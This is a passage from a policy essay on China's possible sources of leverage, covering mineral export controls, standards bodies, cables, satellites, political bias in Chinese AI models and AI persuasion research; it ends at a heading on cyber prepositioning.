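In September 2010 Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim, and Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. Scholars still dispute whether Beijing ordered an embargo or exporters had reached their quotas. Japan released the captain but kept control of the islands. It then found suppliers in Australia and the United States, and its companies learned to make magnets with less of the rare earth dysprosium by putting it only on the surface. Tagami reports that China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from 85% in 2009 to 58% in 2020.

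China imposed its next major controls during the dispute over chips. In August 2023, ten months after Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools, Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. In December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls again, Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

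On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and magnets containing them. The rule covered exports to every country. Shipments fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut or stopped production. The United States responded by restricting sales of chip-design software and jet-engine technology to China, then lifted those restrictions after China agreed to approve licences faster.

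China's Ministry of Commerce announced much broader controls on 9 October 2025, covering five more rare earths, refining equipment and know-how, battery materials and industrial diamonds. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) also claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, chipmaking materials and components if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value.

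The ministry would normally refuse licences for military use. It would decide case by case on goods used to make logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, advanced memory chips or chipmaking tools, and on goods for AI research with potential military uses. The United States had long applied similar rules to foreign goods made with American technology, notably against Huawei.

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026. In return, the United States cut some tariffs and suspended a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. China also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States. But several controls stayed in force, according to the law firm Pillsbury, including the April licence requirements and a ban on selling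 goods with possible military uses to the US military.

The truce has lasted so far, with frequent complaints. On 6 November 2026 American officials told Beijing to deliver the rare earths it had promised (AsiaOne, *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments*, 2026). Three days later China extended the suspension of its new rare earth controls, but only until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It later extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban to 27 January (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, and the next day the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not agreed to an extension beyond 10 January and that China must first ship more rare earths (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth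 shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026).

### Effects on prices and factories

The IEA found that by mid-2026 gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. The price of tungsten, which has needed a Chinese export licence since February 2025, had risen sixfold.

Manufacturers can usually afford such prices because they use so little of each material. The IEA calculates that if rare earth prices tripled, a car would cost only 0.1% more. Shortages do more damage, because a carmaker that cannot get magnets at any price has to stop its assembly line. The IEA estimates that the full October controls would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk. That figure shows how much production depends on the materials, but actual losses would probably be smaller, because China would presumably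 grant some licences and companies would draw on their stocks.

The gallium ban did much less harm. American imports more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms, even though the ban was in force until November. The average price rose by about 30%. Kumar (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, credits a switch to Japanese, German and Canadian suppliers and calls American resilience remarkable. But Japan and Russia, the only primary producers besides China, together made about 9,000 kilograms. Most of what the Americans bought must therefore have been recycled metal, old stock or Chinese gallium shipped through another country. Kumar is right that the ban failed, but the United States may still have depended on China indirectly.

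Germanium was harder to replace. According to Tolcin's figures, American imports of the metal and its dioxide fell by a quarter in 2025, and the European price of the metal was almost three times its 2023 level.

The controls have also led governments to put more money into securing mineral supplies. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. In early 2026 Trump announced Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals (USGS (2026)). Governments of advanced economies committed about $65 billion to mineral projects in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, though they have paid out much less. According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security* (2026), the top supplier's share of rare earth refining fell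 from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and could reach 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time.

### How long a country can hold out

Suppose a country's imports of a mineral stop when it has six months' supply in store. If recycling and substitutes cover a quarter of its needs, the stockpile lasts eight months. If a new refinery takes three years to build, the country then faces more than two years of shortage. The table compares this with a second cut-off, after the country has had time to prepare.

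| | First cut-off | Second cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile, in months of normal use | 6 | 12 |
| Share of needs met by recycling and substitutes | 25% | 60% |
| Extra months this gives | 2 | 18 |
| Months until the stockpile runs out | 8 | 30 |
| Months until the new refinery opens | 36 | 24 |
| Months of shortage | 28 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but real stocks can be smaller. American companies use 19,000 kilograms of gallium a year and held about 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025, roughly two months' supply.

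Preparing for export controls is cheap compared with the damage they could do. The IEA estimates that stockpiling a year's imports of magnet rare earths for all countries outside China would have a net cost of about $200 million a year. Building enough mines, refineries and magnet plants to meet those countries' needs would cost about $60 billion over ten years. Export controls give China the most leverage the first time it uses them, because each use gives its customers another reason to make these preparations.

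China's leverage weakens slowly, though, and it can recover. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths had returned to around 70% by 2024. The American mining company Molycorp, which had expanded after the 2010 crisis, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. Tagami warns that Chinese producers could again push prices down by increasing output, and thinks governments will have to commit to buying a new refinery's entire output. China could also slow the building of refineries by withholding equipment, as its October controls would have allowed. The IEA says some of this machinery can already take several years to get from suppliers outside China.

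### Concessions without obedience

Japan has been the clearest test of whether mineral controls can make a country obey. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japanese forces might get involved in a war over Taiwan. China demanded a retraction and in January 2026 tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reports that by June China had exported no dysprosium or terbium to Japan all year and had stopped nearly all supplies of some forms of tungsten.

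The controls hurt Japan, where company filings showed the shortage beginning to affect the wider economy, according to *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026). In October the Financial Times reported that Tokyo had asked for American help in easing the restrictions because it feared running short of yttrium. Beijing replied that it aimed to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). In November a group of 12 Japanese experts and former officials warned that the country might have to ration rare earths among companies if the controls continued, Segye Ilbo reports.

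Takaichi was still refusing to retract her remarks in June, seven months after making them. Companies had used their stockpiles and recycled more. Mitsubishi Materials, which processes tungsten, was getting about 70% of its raw material from scrap. China had also kept exporting light rare earths, and The Straits Times suggests that it was trying to avoid provoking the United States. A total ban might have been more effective, but it would also have given Japan's allies more reason to help.

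China has had more success with smaller demands. Besides suspending its ownership rule, Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 AI chip to China in July 2025, a decision the US commerce secretary linked to the deal on magnets. These are real gains for China's AI industry, but they have not prevented further US controls. Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips again just before the November 2026 summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), although the truce was due to expire within weeks.

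Mineral controls could also slow rivals' AI by stopping production of chipmaking machines or data-centre equipment. In the earlier example, where US-aligned states start with 100 units of compute and add 100 a year, a six-month halt in new chips would leave them with 350 units after three years instead of 400. Their existing chips would keep running. The delay might be shorter, because chipmakers can outbid carmakers for scarce materials and governments can reserve supplies for them. Even a few months' delay could help China if it already had a narrow lead and AI was advancing very quickly.

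### What the other side can withhold

China is exposed to retaliation because it still needs foreign chips, chipmaking machines, design software and jet engines. It also imports much of the bauxite from which it recovers gallium and gets some of its rare earth ore from Myanmar. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes how American controls push China to seek its own leverage, and how each side's measures provoke the other's. A threat therefore risks much more harm to China than the $81 million in lost sales suggests.

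If a Chinese lead in AI came with the ability to make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, Washington would have less to withhold in retaliation, and Beijing could keep its mineral controls in place for longer. Better AI might also help Beijing trace minerals through foreign supply chains and catch resellers. But a long cut-off would give other countries time to build refineries, and a worldwide one would give the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea a common reason to pay for them.

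## Influence over technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different companies work together or meet the same requirements. A Samsung phone can connect to a Nokia mast because both follow the same mobile standard. If Chinese companies and officials wrote the standards for AI and the networks that carry it, the rest of the world would build its products to Chinese designs. Other countries can build refineries to replace Chinese minerals, but they would find it much harder to replace a standard that billions of devices already follow.

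### How a standard is made

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with 194 member states. Companies can join its discussions, but only states can vote at the assembly that plans its standards work every four years, as the Internet Society's *WTSA-24 Background Paper* (2024) explains. Between assemblies, study groups draft the standards, which the ITU calls recommendations. Under the procedure in ITU (2024) for drafts that affect policy or regulation, the agency first asks member states whether the study group may consider approving the draft. If at least 70% of replies are favourable, the group meets, and the draft passes only if no member state at the meeting opposes it. One government can therefore delay a draft, at least until the next assembly. Technical drafts normally follow a faster procedure without this formal consultation, so they attract less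 notice.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover most other industries. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. According to ISO, a new project needs support from a majority of the countries participating in the relevant committee, and at least five of them must supply experts. The experts write a draft, the committee revises it, and all of ISO's full members then vote on it in two rounds. In each round, two-thirds of the committee's participating countries must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against.

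SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, works in the same way. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists 40 participating countries in one place and 45 in another. If there are 45, a draft needs 30 votes, and China has one. Wael Diab, an American, chairs the committee until the end of 2027, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat.

In 3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, companies make the decisions. At least four members must back a new project. Engineers then submit technical papers and debate them to try to reach consensus. If they can't, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast. 3GPP also limits any corporate group to 16 votes, so Huawei cannot win by signing up dozens of subsidiaries. If Chinese companies cast 40% of the votes and always voted together, they could block any proposal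 put to a vote, but to pass one of their own they would need just over half of the remaining votes.

### What a country can gain

A country that shapes a standard can earn income from standard-essential patents, which cover inventions that anyone following the standard must use. Patently's *The world's leading 5G patent owners* (2025) reports that Chinese owners held 40.8% of the patent families declared essential to 5G at the end of 2024. A patent family is the set of patents on one invention in different countries. China's patent office had put the country's share at nearly 40% in 2022, and Huawei's alone at 14%, according to China IP Law Update (2022).

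These shares are a poor guide to who owns the essential 5G patents, because companies declare their own patents and the body that records the declarations doesn't check them. PA Consulting's *5G Standard Essential Patents Transparency* (2025) finds that fewer than half of the patents declared for any generation of mobile technology are essential. Counting the technical papers that companies submit to 3GPP has similar problems. In LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (2026), Huawei ranks first for both the number of papers and the number of 5G patent families, but the American company Qualcomm ranks first for the value of its patents and only fourth for papers. Companies submitted more than 90,000 technical papers on 5G in 2024, and many of them must have dealt with small details.

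The income is also modest for a country of China's size. LexisNexis (2026) puts the 5G licensing market at about $15 billion a year. If Chinese companies collected 40.8% of that, they would earn about $6 billion, or roughly 0.03% of China's national income. In practice they earn much less. Huawei earned $560 million from licensing in 2022, and Patently reports that the company has paid about three times as much in royalties as it has collected.

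China could try to use its patents as a chokepoint by refusing to license them. But owners of essential patents must usually offer licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and courts can decide what those terms are. In 2023 a court in Chongqing became the first in China to set worldwide royalty rates, in a dispute between Nokia and the Chinese phone maker Oppo. A British court had done so earlier, in a case against Huawei. CSIS's *The New SEP Powerhouse* notes that the Chongqing court refused to examine which patents were truly essential, an approach that favours companies with many declared patents. Rulings on royalty rates can shift a lot of money between companies, but patent owners depend on courts to enforce their patents. If China used Huawei's German patents to threaten Germany, the German government could suspend them. The United States confiscated thousands of German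 chemical patents during the First World War and licensed them to American companies.

A company whose method becomes the standard also gains a head start. Its engineers already understand the method and its products nearly comply with the standard, so it can start selling while its rivals are still redesigning their products. But rivals can read the same standard, and Nokia and Ericsson sell 5G equipment worldwide even though Huawei holds more patents.

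Standards can also favour a political use of technology. If a standard for street cameras includes face recognition, manufacturers will build it in, and police forces can buy it cheaply. This makes repression easier for governments that buy the cameras, but it does not make them obey Beijing.

A standard with a hidden flaw would be more useful to Beijing, because it could let Chinese spies read foreign communications. In 2013, leaked documents indicated that the US National Security Agency had planted a weakness in an ISO-standard method for generating encryption keys. ISO's members later rejected two ciphers the agency had designed, partly because they no longer trusted it. With much better AI than anyone else, China might be able to hide a flaw that foreign experts could not find, but it would still have to persuade them to adopt a Chinese design.

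### Proposals made and proposals adopted

Many accounts measure China's influence over technical standards by counting the proposals it submits to standards bodies, but other members often reject or amend those proposals, and a standard can pass without anyone abroad using it.

| Chinese proposal | Body | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| TD-SCDMA, a 3G mobile system | ITU | Accepted in 2000, but hardly used outside China |
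| WAPI, a security system for Wi-Fi | ISO and IEC | Rejected in 2006 |
| Polar codes, which correct errors in 5G signals | 3GPP | Adopted in 2016 for control signals, while a rival method backed by Qualcomm carries the data |
| New IP, a redesign of the internet | ITU | Not adopted |
| Facial recognition and video surveillance | ITU | Some standards adopted |

Huawei was the main supporter of polar codes. Lenovo, another Chinese company, at first preferred the rival method, and Chinese internet users accused it of disloyalty when they found out. Chinese companies evidently do not always vote together, though Lenovo's experience may have made others more careful.

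New IP was the most ambitious of these proposals. Huawei, China's state-owned telecoms companies and a Chinese ministry brought it to the ITU in 2019. Today's internet passes packets of data between independent networks without guaranteeing when they will arrive. Huawei argued that holograms and remote surgery would need such guarantees, and that the network itself should do more to manage traffic. Critics replied that this would make it easier for governments to track users or cut them off. They also objected to moving the design of the internet from the engineers of the Internet Engineering Task Force to the ITU, where states make the decisions. The task force, the United States and several European governments opposed the plan, and the ITU's study groups did not take it up. Chinese companies have since brought back parts of it under other names.

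A Chinese engineer, Zhao Houlin, was the ITU's secretary-general throughout this dispute. Chinese nationals also led ISO from 2015 to 2017 and the IEC from 2020 to 2022. Such posts bring contacts and some control over the agenda, but Zhao could not make member states accept New IP. When his term ended, they chose an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, over a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25.

China has done better with surveillance standards. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Few Western companies take part in this work, so the Chinese drafts met little competition. The standards matter most in poorer countries, which often adopt ITU recommendations as national policy because they lack the experts to write their own standards.

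### 6G and AI

Companies in 3GPP began studying 6G in 2025 and expect to finish the first full standard around the end of the decade. TT Consultants' *China Is Building Its Own 6G Standards* says China accounts for over 40% of 6G patent filings. The firm sells patent services, so it has an interest in making the race sound urgent. Nobody can know yet which patents will be essential to the standard, because it doesn't exist.

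Rhodium Group describes a Chinese strategy of proving a technology at home and then using that success to shape global standards. China has begun reserving radio frequencies and proposing standards for connected factories and vehicles. The strategy depends on access to foreign markets, but the G7 countries and their partners might agree on security standards that exclude Chinese equipment. The world could then have two versions of 6G. China would have more control over its own version, but fewer countries would use it.

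In 2024 China's industry ministry also set targets for AI standards, calling for at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and for Chinese participation in more than 20 international ones. SC 42, the international standards committee for AI, had published 32 standards by September 2024 and was working on 44 more. These cover topics such as the quality of training data and how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI. A country that rewrote them could make compliance cheaper for its own companies, but the standards do not give anyone control over another country's models.

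China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is outside the UN system, could give Beijing a friendlier place to write AI rules. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) links it to Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards. The 29 founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts 10 African and 12 Asian members, and press reports name no G7 members. If the members adopted common standards based on Chinese practice, Chinese companies would find it easier to sell to them. Countries outside the organisation could ignore those standards unless they wanted to sell to members too.

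Better AI would help China draft proposals and file patents much faster. But China would still have one vote in SC 42, and other members would probably respond to many more proposals by tightening the rules on submitting them.

### Standards without a vote

The most important standards in AI arguably never go through a committee. Companies and programmers copy whatever works, and eventually everyone else has to make their products compatible with it. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips, became the usual choice for AI in this way. Programs written for CUDA need reworking before they run on another company's chips, so customers have a reason to keep buying from Nvidia. Huawei has an equivalent called CANN, and in 2025 it said it would open the code to outside developers. If the most popular Chinese models ran best with CANN, their users would have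 a reason to buy Huawei's chips.

Losing access to such a standard can be very damaging. Most phones outside China that are not made by Apple run Google's Android. In 2019 the US government restricted sales of American technology to Huawei, and Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the open-source part of Android, but its phone sales outside China collapsed because few foreign customers wanted a phone without Google's apps. But Huawei survived and wrote its own operating system, and the Chinese government made no vital concessions.

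Google's leverage in that case came from the apps it could withhold. A format that anyone can copy gives its inventor much less power. DeepSeek, for example, designed its service to accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a programmer can switch between them by changing a few lines of code. OpenAI's format became a standard and made it easier for customers to leave. Chinese open-weight models give Beijing little leverage because anyone can copy them. AI that writes software well should also make it cheaper to move programs from one company's chips to another's.

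China would gain more from informal standards if its AI were years ahead. Foreign companies would then build their products around Chinese models and chips because nothing else was as good, and switching later would be expensive even after other countries had caught up. Standards could therefore prolong a Chinese advantage, which matters for the premise that China's position would last, but they could hardly create one. In the 1990s, European companies and governments had more success with GSM, their second-generation mobile standard, than China has had with any of its own standards. Networks in more than 200 countries and territories came to use GSM, and Nokia and Ericsson made a great deal of money, but no European government could use it to make another country change its alliances.

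## Control of communications and information

Writing a communications standard gives a country little power over the messages sent with it, but running the cables and satellites may let it read, delay or stop them. A country that could shape what foreigners believe might not need to threaten their governments.

Such power is usually called information dominance, a term with two meanings. In military use, it means knowing more than the enemy during a battle and limiting what the enemy can learn. China might achieve that around Taiwan for a few weeks. In its much broader political sense, the term means controlling what other societies can communicate, know and believe, in peace and war. This control has three layers: carrying data, providing positioning and timing signals, and shaping what people read and believe.

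### Undersea cables

Undersea cables carry more than 95% of the data that travels between continents. Groups of telecoms companies own many of them, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon own or part-own a growing number. The owners hire a specialist to make the cable and lay it from a ship. They also need permission from each country where the cable comes ashore. A landing station there connects it to the national network. When a cable breaks, a repair ship hooks the two ends, lifts them and splices in a new piece.

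Four companies build nearly all long undersea cables: SubCom of the United States, ASN of France, NEC of Japan and HMN Tech of China, which used to be part of Huawei. CSIS put the combined market share of the first three at 87% in 2021 and HMN Tech's at 11%. Reuters reported in 2023 that HMN Tech was due to build only 7% of the cable then under development, measured by length.

American pressure is one reason for that low figure. HMN Tech was close to winning the contract for SeaMeWe-6, a 19,200-kilometre cable from Singapore to France, with a bid of about $500 million. The US government warned the cable's owners that it might impose sanctions on HMN Tech, and offered training grants to telecoms companies along the route. In 2022 the owners chose SubCom, at about $600 million. In 2025 the US communications regulator adopted rules under which it will normally refuse cable licences to companies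 that China or another "foreign adversary" controls. HMN Tech still wins work elsewhere, and has announced a contract to build the PASELA cable system for Indonesia's eastern provinces (HMN Tech, 2026).

A company that builds an undersea cable could hide listening equipment in the landing station or in the amplifiers along the seabed. But phones and browsers encrypt most internet traffic before it reaches the cable, so a spy would learn who was communicating with whom, and how much, without being able to read the messages. China could store the messages in the hope of breaking the encryption later. A cable's owner has more power than its builder, because it can refuse to carry a customer's data. A repair company can delay repairs. SBSS, a Shanghai company that China Telecom part-owns, repairs many of East Asia's cables, and US officials have warned that it could use its ships to tamper with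 them.

Cutting an undersea cable takes only a ship and an anchor. In February 2023 two Chinese vessels broke both cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands within a week, and about 14,000 people had very poor internet service for some 50 days. Taiwan did not establish that this was deliberate. But in 2025 a Taiwanese court found a Chinese captain guilty of deliberately cutting a cable to the Penghu islands and sentenced him to three years in prison. In the Baltic, two cables broke in November 2024 as the Chinese ship Yi Peng 3 passed over them dragging its anchor. Swedish investigators could not determine whether the crew broke them on purpose. Few internet users noticed the breaks, because the data took other routes.

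If a country had ten equal cables, each half full, an attacker would have to cut six before the others ran short of capacity. If each repair took two weeks, the attacker would have to make about three new cuts a week to keep six out of action. Matsu had only two cables, and a blockaded Taiwan could not count on repair ships reaching it. Brazil, by contrast, has many cables, and Germany also has land links to all its neighbours.

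An AI lead could help China sort through intercepted traffic and perhaps find flaws in its encryption. Finding such flaws would help China's spies far more than any contract to build cables. But an AI lead would not give China ownership of the cables, and other countries can afford to build more. New cables have cost an average of a little over $2 billion a year for the past nine years, according to TeleGeography's *Pre-Conference Reading List* (2026). The nine-year total is about 7% of what TSMC has committed to invest in the United States. Thompson (2026), an analyst at S&P Global, describes the expansion as rapid and sustained, and HMN Tech's rivals are still improving their technology. Tagare (2025) reports that NEC, SubCom and ASN are each developing a different way to carry a million billion bits per second.

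### Internet satellites

Satellites in low orbit can carry data to places without cables, and the American company SpaceX dominates this business with Starlink. China is building two rival networks: Guowang, owned by the state company China SatNet, and Qianfan, a commercial network backed by Shanghai's government.

| | Satellites, November 2026 | Added per month in 2026 | Planned total |
|---|---|---|---|
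| Starlink | 11,177 working | about 140, after losses | 42,000 |
| Qianfan | 274 launched | about 16 | 15,000 |
| Guowang | about 250 launched | about 10 | 13,000 |

The Starlink count comes from Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026), and the growth rate comes from comparing it with the 10,020 satellites Scientific American reported in March. The Chinese figures combine the launch list in Orbital Radar's *China's Satellite Internet* with two later reports. *Chinese private rocket launches 18 satellites, boosting low-orbit internet constellation* (Deng, 2026) gives an official total of 256 Qianfan satellites in late October, just before another 18 were launched. Global Times' *China launches new internet satellite group* (2026) reports the launch of the 30th Guowang group on 20 November.

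Qianfan aims to have 324 satellites by the end of 2026 and 1,296 in its first phase. At this year's pace, it would complete that phase in early 2032. *Starlink rival Qianfan hits satellite milestone* (Ling, 2026) reports that the company is under pressure to launch faster. As of 1 August, 22 of Qianfan's 239 satellites in orbit had broken down, including 16 of the 18 in the second batch, and only 122 had reached their working orbits (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026).

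Satellites wear out, so the launch rate also limits the size of the fleet. If each one lasts seven years, launching 26 a month can sustain a fleet of at most about 2,200. To sustain a fleet the size of today's Starlink, China would have to launch about five times as many satellites each month as it does now. Better AI could help design the rockets and automate the factories, but China would still have to build and test the hardware.

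The owner of such a network can refuse service at a critical moment. In 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, turned down a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Qianfan has trial agreements in Brazil, Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Turkey, and might one day give Beijing similar power over remote areas or armies that relied on it. But those countries could also buy from Starlink or its European competitor OneWeb, and most of their people would still use cables and phone masts. Guowang may matter more militarily. The Space Review quotes Chinese reports that its satellites can carry radar and cameras as well as communications equipment, which would help Chinese forces find ships far from China.

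### Position and time

BeiDou is China's equivalent of the American Global Positioning System (GPS). Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time from an atomic clock. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the time the signal took to arrive. It needs three satellites to fix its position and a fourth to correct its own clock. An error of one millionth of a second in a satellite's clock would make the calculated distance wrong by 300 metres. Power grids, phone networks and stock exchanges also use these signals to keep time.

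China completed the current version of BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, in 2020. It covers the whole world, is more accurate in Asia than elsewhere, and can carry short text messages. Chinese ships, lorries and phones use it. China's armed forces also use it and have an encrypted signal, which Pakistan's military can reportedly access too. After interference with GPS during its war with Israel in June 2025, Iran said it was considering a move to BeiDou.

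If Beijing switched off the public signal of BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, over Germany, most people there would not notice, because ordinary phones also use GPS, the European Union's Galileo and Russia's GLONASS. If BeiDou broadcast false times instead, a well-designed receiver could detect that its signal disagreed with the other three and ignore it. China would have more leverage over a foreign army whose missiles relied on the encrypted signal, but the armies most likely to choose BeiDou belong to countries already friendly to China.

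Jamming is a more practical threat. Satellite navigation signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a transmitter can drown them out across a wide area, and Russia has done this around the Baltic for years. But a jammer works only within range, and a country can use one without owning a satellite system. To become the world's only supplier of satellite positioning and timing, China would have to disable the American, Russian and European satellites, which would mean attacking three nuclear powers (the United States, Russia and France) at once. AI would, if anything, make BeiDou less useful as leverage, because a drone that can match camera images to a map can navigate without satellites.

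### Political content in Chinese models

Chinese law requires AI services offered to the public in China to follow the Communist Party's line, and the models still follow it to some extent when foreigners use them. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

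CAISI has a stake in these results, since its parent department promotes American AI and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to announce that "American AI dominates". But other researchers have found the same difference between languages. *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with an OpenAI model and classed 2.4% of DeepSeek's answers in Traditional Chinese as propaganda, compared with 1.6% of the OpenAI model's. It found no gap between the two models in English.

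European tests found bias on subjects other than China. Sarah Cook, writing for the think tank CEPA, describes an Estonian intelligence report in which DeepSeek, asked about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, added unprompted that China had "consistently supported peace and dialogue". A separate audit of only seven questions found that several of DeepSeek's answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin claims, while those in English and Ukrainian were mostly accurate. A Swedish-funded study tested models from ten companies, some of which had built theirs on Chinese models, and found none completely free of Chinese guidance. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had served as the base for about 2,800 other models, including a Brazilian legal research tool. Developers can remove some of the bias by retraining a model, but only if they know it is there.

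Beijing can also influence American models, because they learn from the open web. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models from 2023 and 2024 gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models are considerably better at completing phrases from state media, which suggests they have memorised more of it. The effect is probably greatest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. China does not need a lead in AI to influence models this way, and any other government can do it too.

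### How well AI persuades

A slanted answer matters only if it changes what people think or do. CNAS (2026) warns that AI will make Chinese influence campaigns more effective, and controlled experiments give some idea of how large that effect might be.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. People who talked to the leading models moved about 9 to 12 points more than a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained for one of those models. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

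A lead in models would add little to China's ability to persuade people. Each tenfold increase in training compute made a model only 1.6 points more persuasive. A small open-weight model that could run on a laptop gained about 3 points from extra training in persuasion, which made it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Many governments and parties could therefore have a persuasive AI model, including those wanting to argue against China. Giving a model information about the user added less than half a point on average. This is some evidence against Amodei's fear of a personal assistant that reshapes its user's opinions, although nobody has tested an assistant that someone has used for years.

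Persuading people to act is a different task from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Signing a petition takes almost no effort, and the participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues think that getting people to engage may be the main bottleneck.

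Labelling a chatbot as Chinese may do little to protect people from being persuaded by it. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated GPT-4o, which was given an invented name. Some were told it was American and others that it was Chinese. Before the debate, people trusted the intentions of the "Chinese" chatbot less, but it changed their minds about as much as the "American" one did. The topics were government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid, so Americans might be more guarded if a chatbot labelled as Chinese argued for abandoning Taiwan.

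A Chinese chatbot's influence on a country's politics would depend more on how many people use it than on how persuasive it is. Suppose 3% of adults use the chatbot, all of them discuss politics with it, and the conversation shifts each user's opinion by 10 points, of which 40% lasts. Average opinion among all adults would shift by 0.12 points. If 60% used it, the shift would be 2.4 points, which could matter in a close election. China would need a large lead in model quality or price to win that many users abroad, and it would probably lose many of them if journalists showed that it was manipulating the answers.

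### Obedience or noise

Chinese influence campaigns have so far done little to make people act as Beijing wants. In 2023 Meta removed more than 7,700 Facebook accounts belonging to a Chinese network that had posted on over 50 platforms, and found that the network had hardly any real readers. Taiwan has probably faced more of these campaigns than anywhere else, yet in January 2024 its voters elected Lai Ching-te, the presidential candidate Beijing liked least.

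Better AI could make the campaigns harder to ignore. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system that collects data on individuals, builds psychological profiles and writes messages to suit each person. GoLaxy had files on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The documents indicate that it had worked in Hong Kong and Taiwan but do not show a campaign in the United States, and they are better evidence of its aims than of its effectiveness. The company denied the account.

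If every government and party used such tools, people might come to trust less of what they read. That could help China, though it would not make people obey Beijing. Qin broke up the alliance of 247 BC with a rumour that only one king had to believe. A modern campaign could try to convince Filipinos that the Americans would desert them, or Americans that Japan was not worth defending. Such doubts are easier to spread than loyalty to China, and they would be enough to slow a coalition down.

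China's government shapes opinion at home by blocking foreign websites, deleting posts and punishing people who write them. It cannot do these things in Brazil or Germany, where people can choose a non-Chinese chatbot and the government can ban Chinese ones, as India banned TikTok. Beijing would need an obedient Brazilian government before it could control what Brazilians read as closely as it controls what Chinese people read.

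## Cyber access placed in foreign infrastructure in advance

Beijing might not need a friendly government in Brazil or Germany if its hackers could switch off the country's electricity. To do that at a moment of their choosing, they would have to get into the power companies' computers beforehand. Security officials call this prepositioning, which means gaining hidden access to another country's networks in peacetime to be able to disrupt them later. Hackers who are prepositioning mostly wait once they are inside, while others steal information or try to stop the network working. All of them start by breaking in, so investigators have to infer their purpose from the networks they choose and what they do inside them.

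### Volt Typhoon

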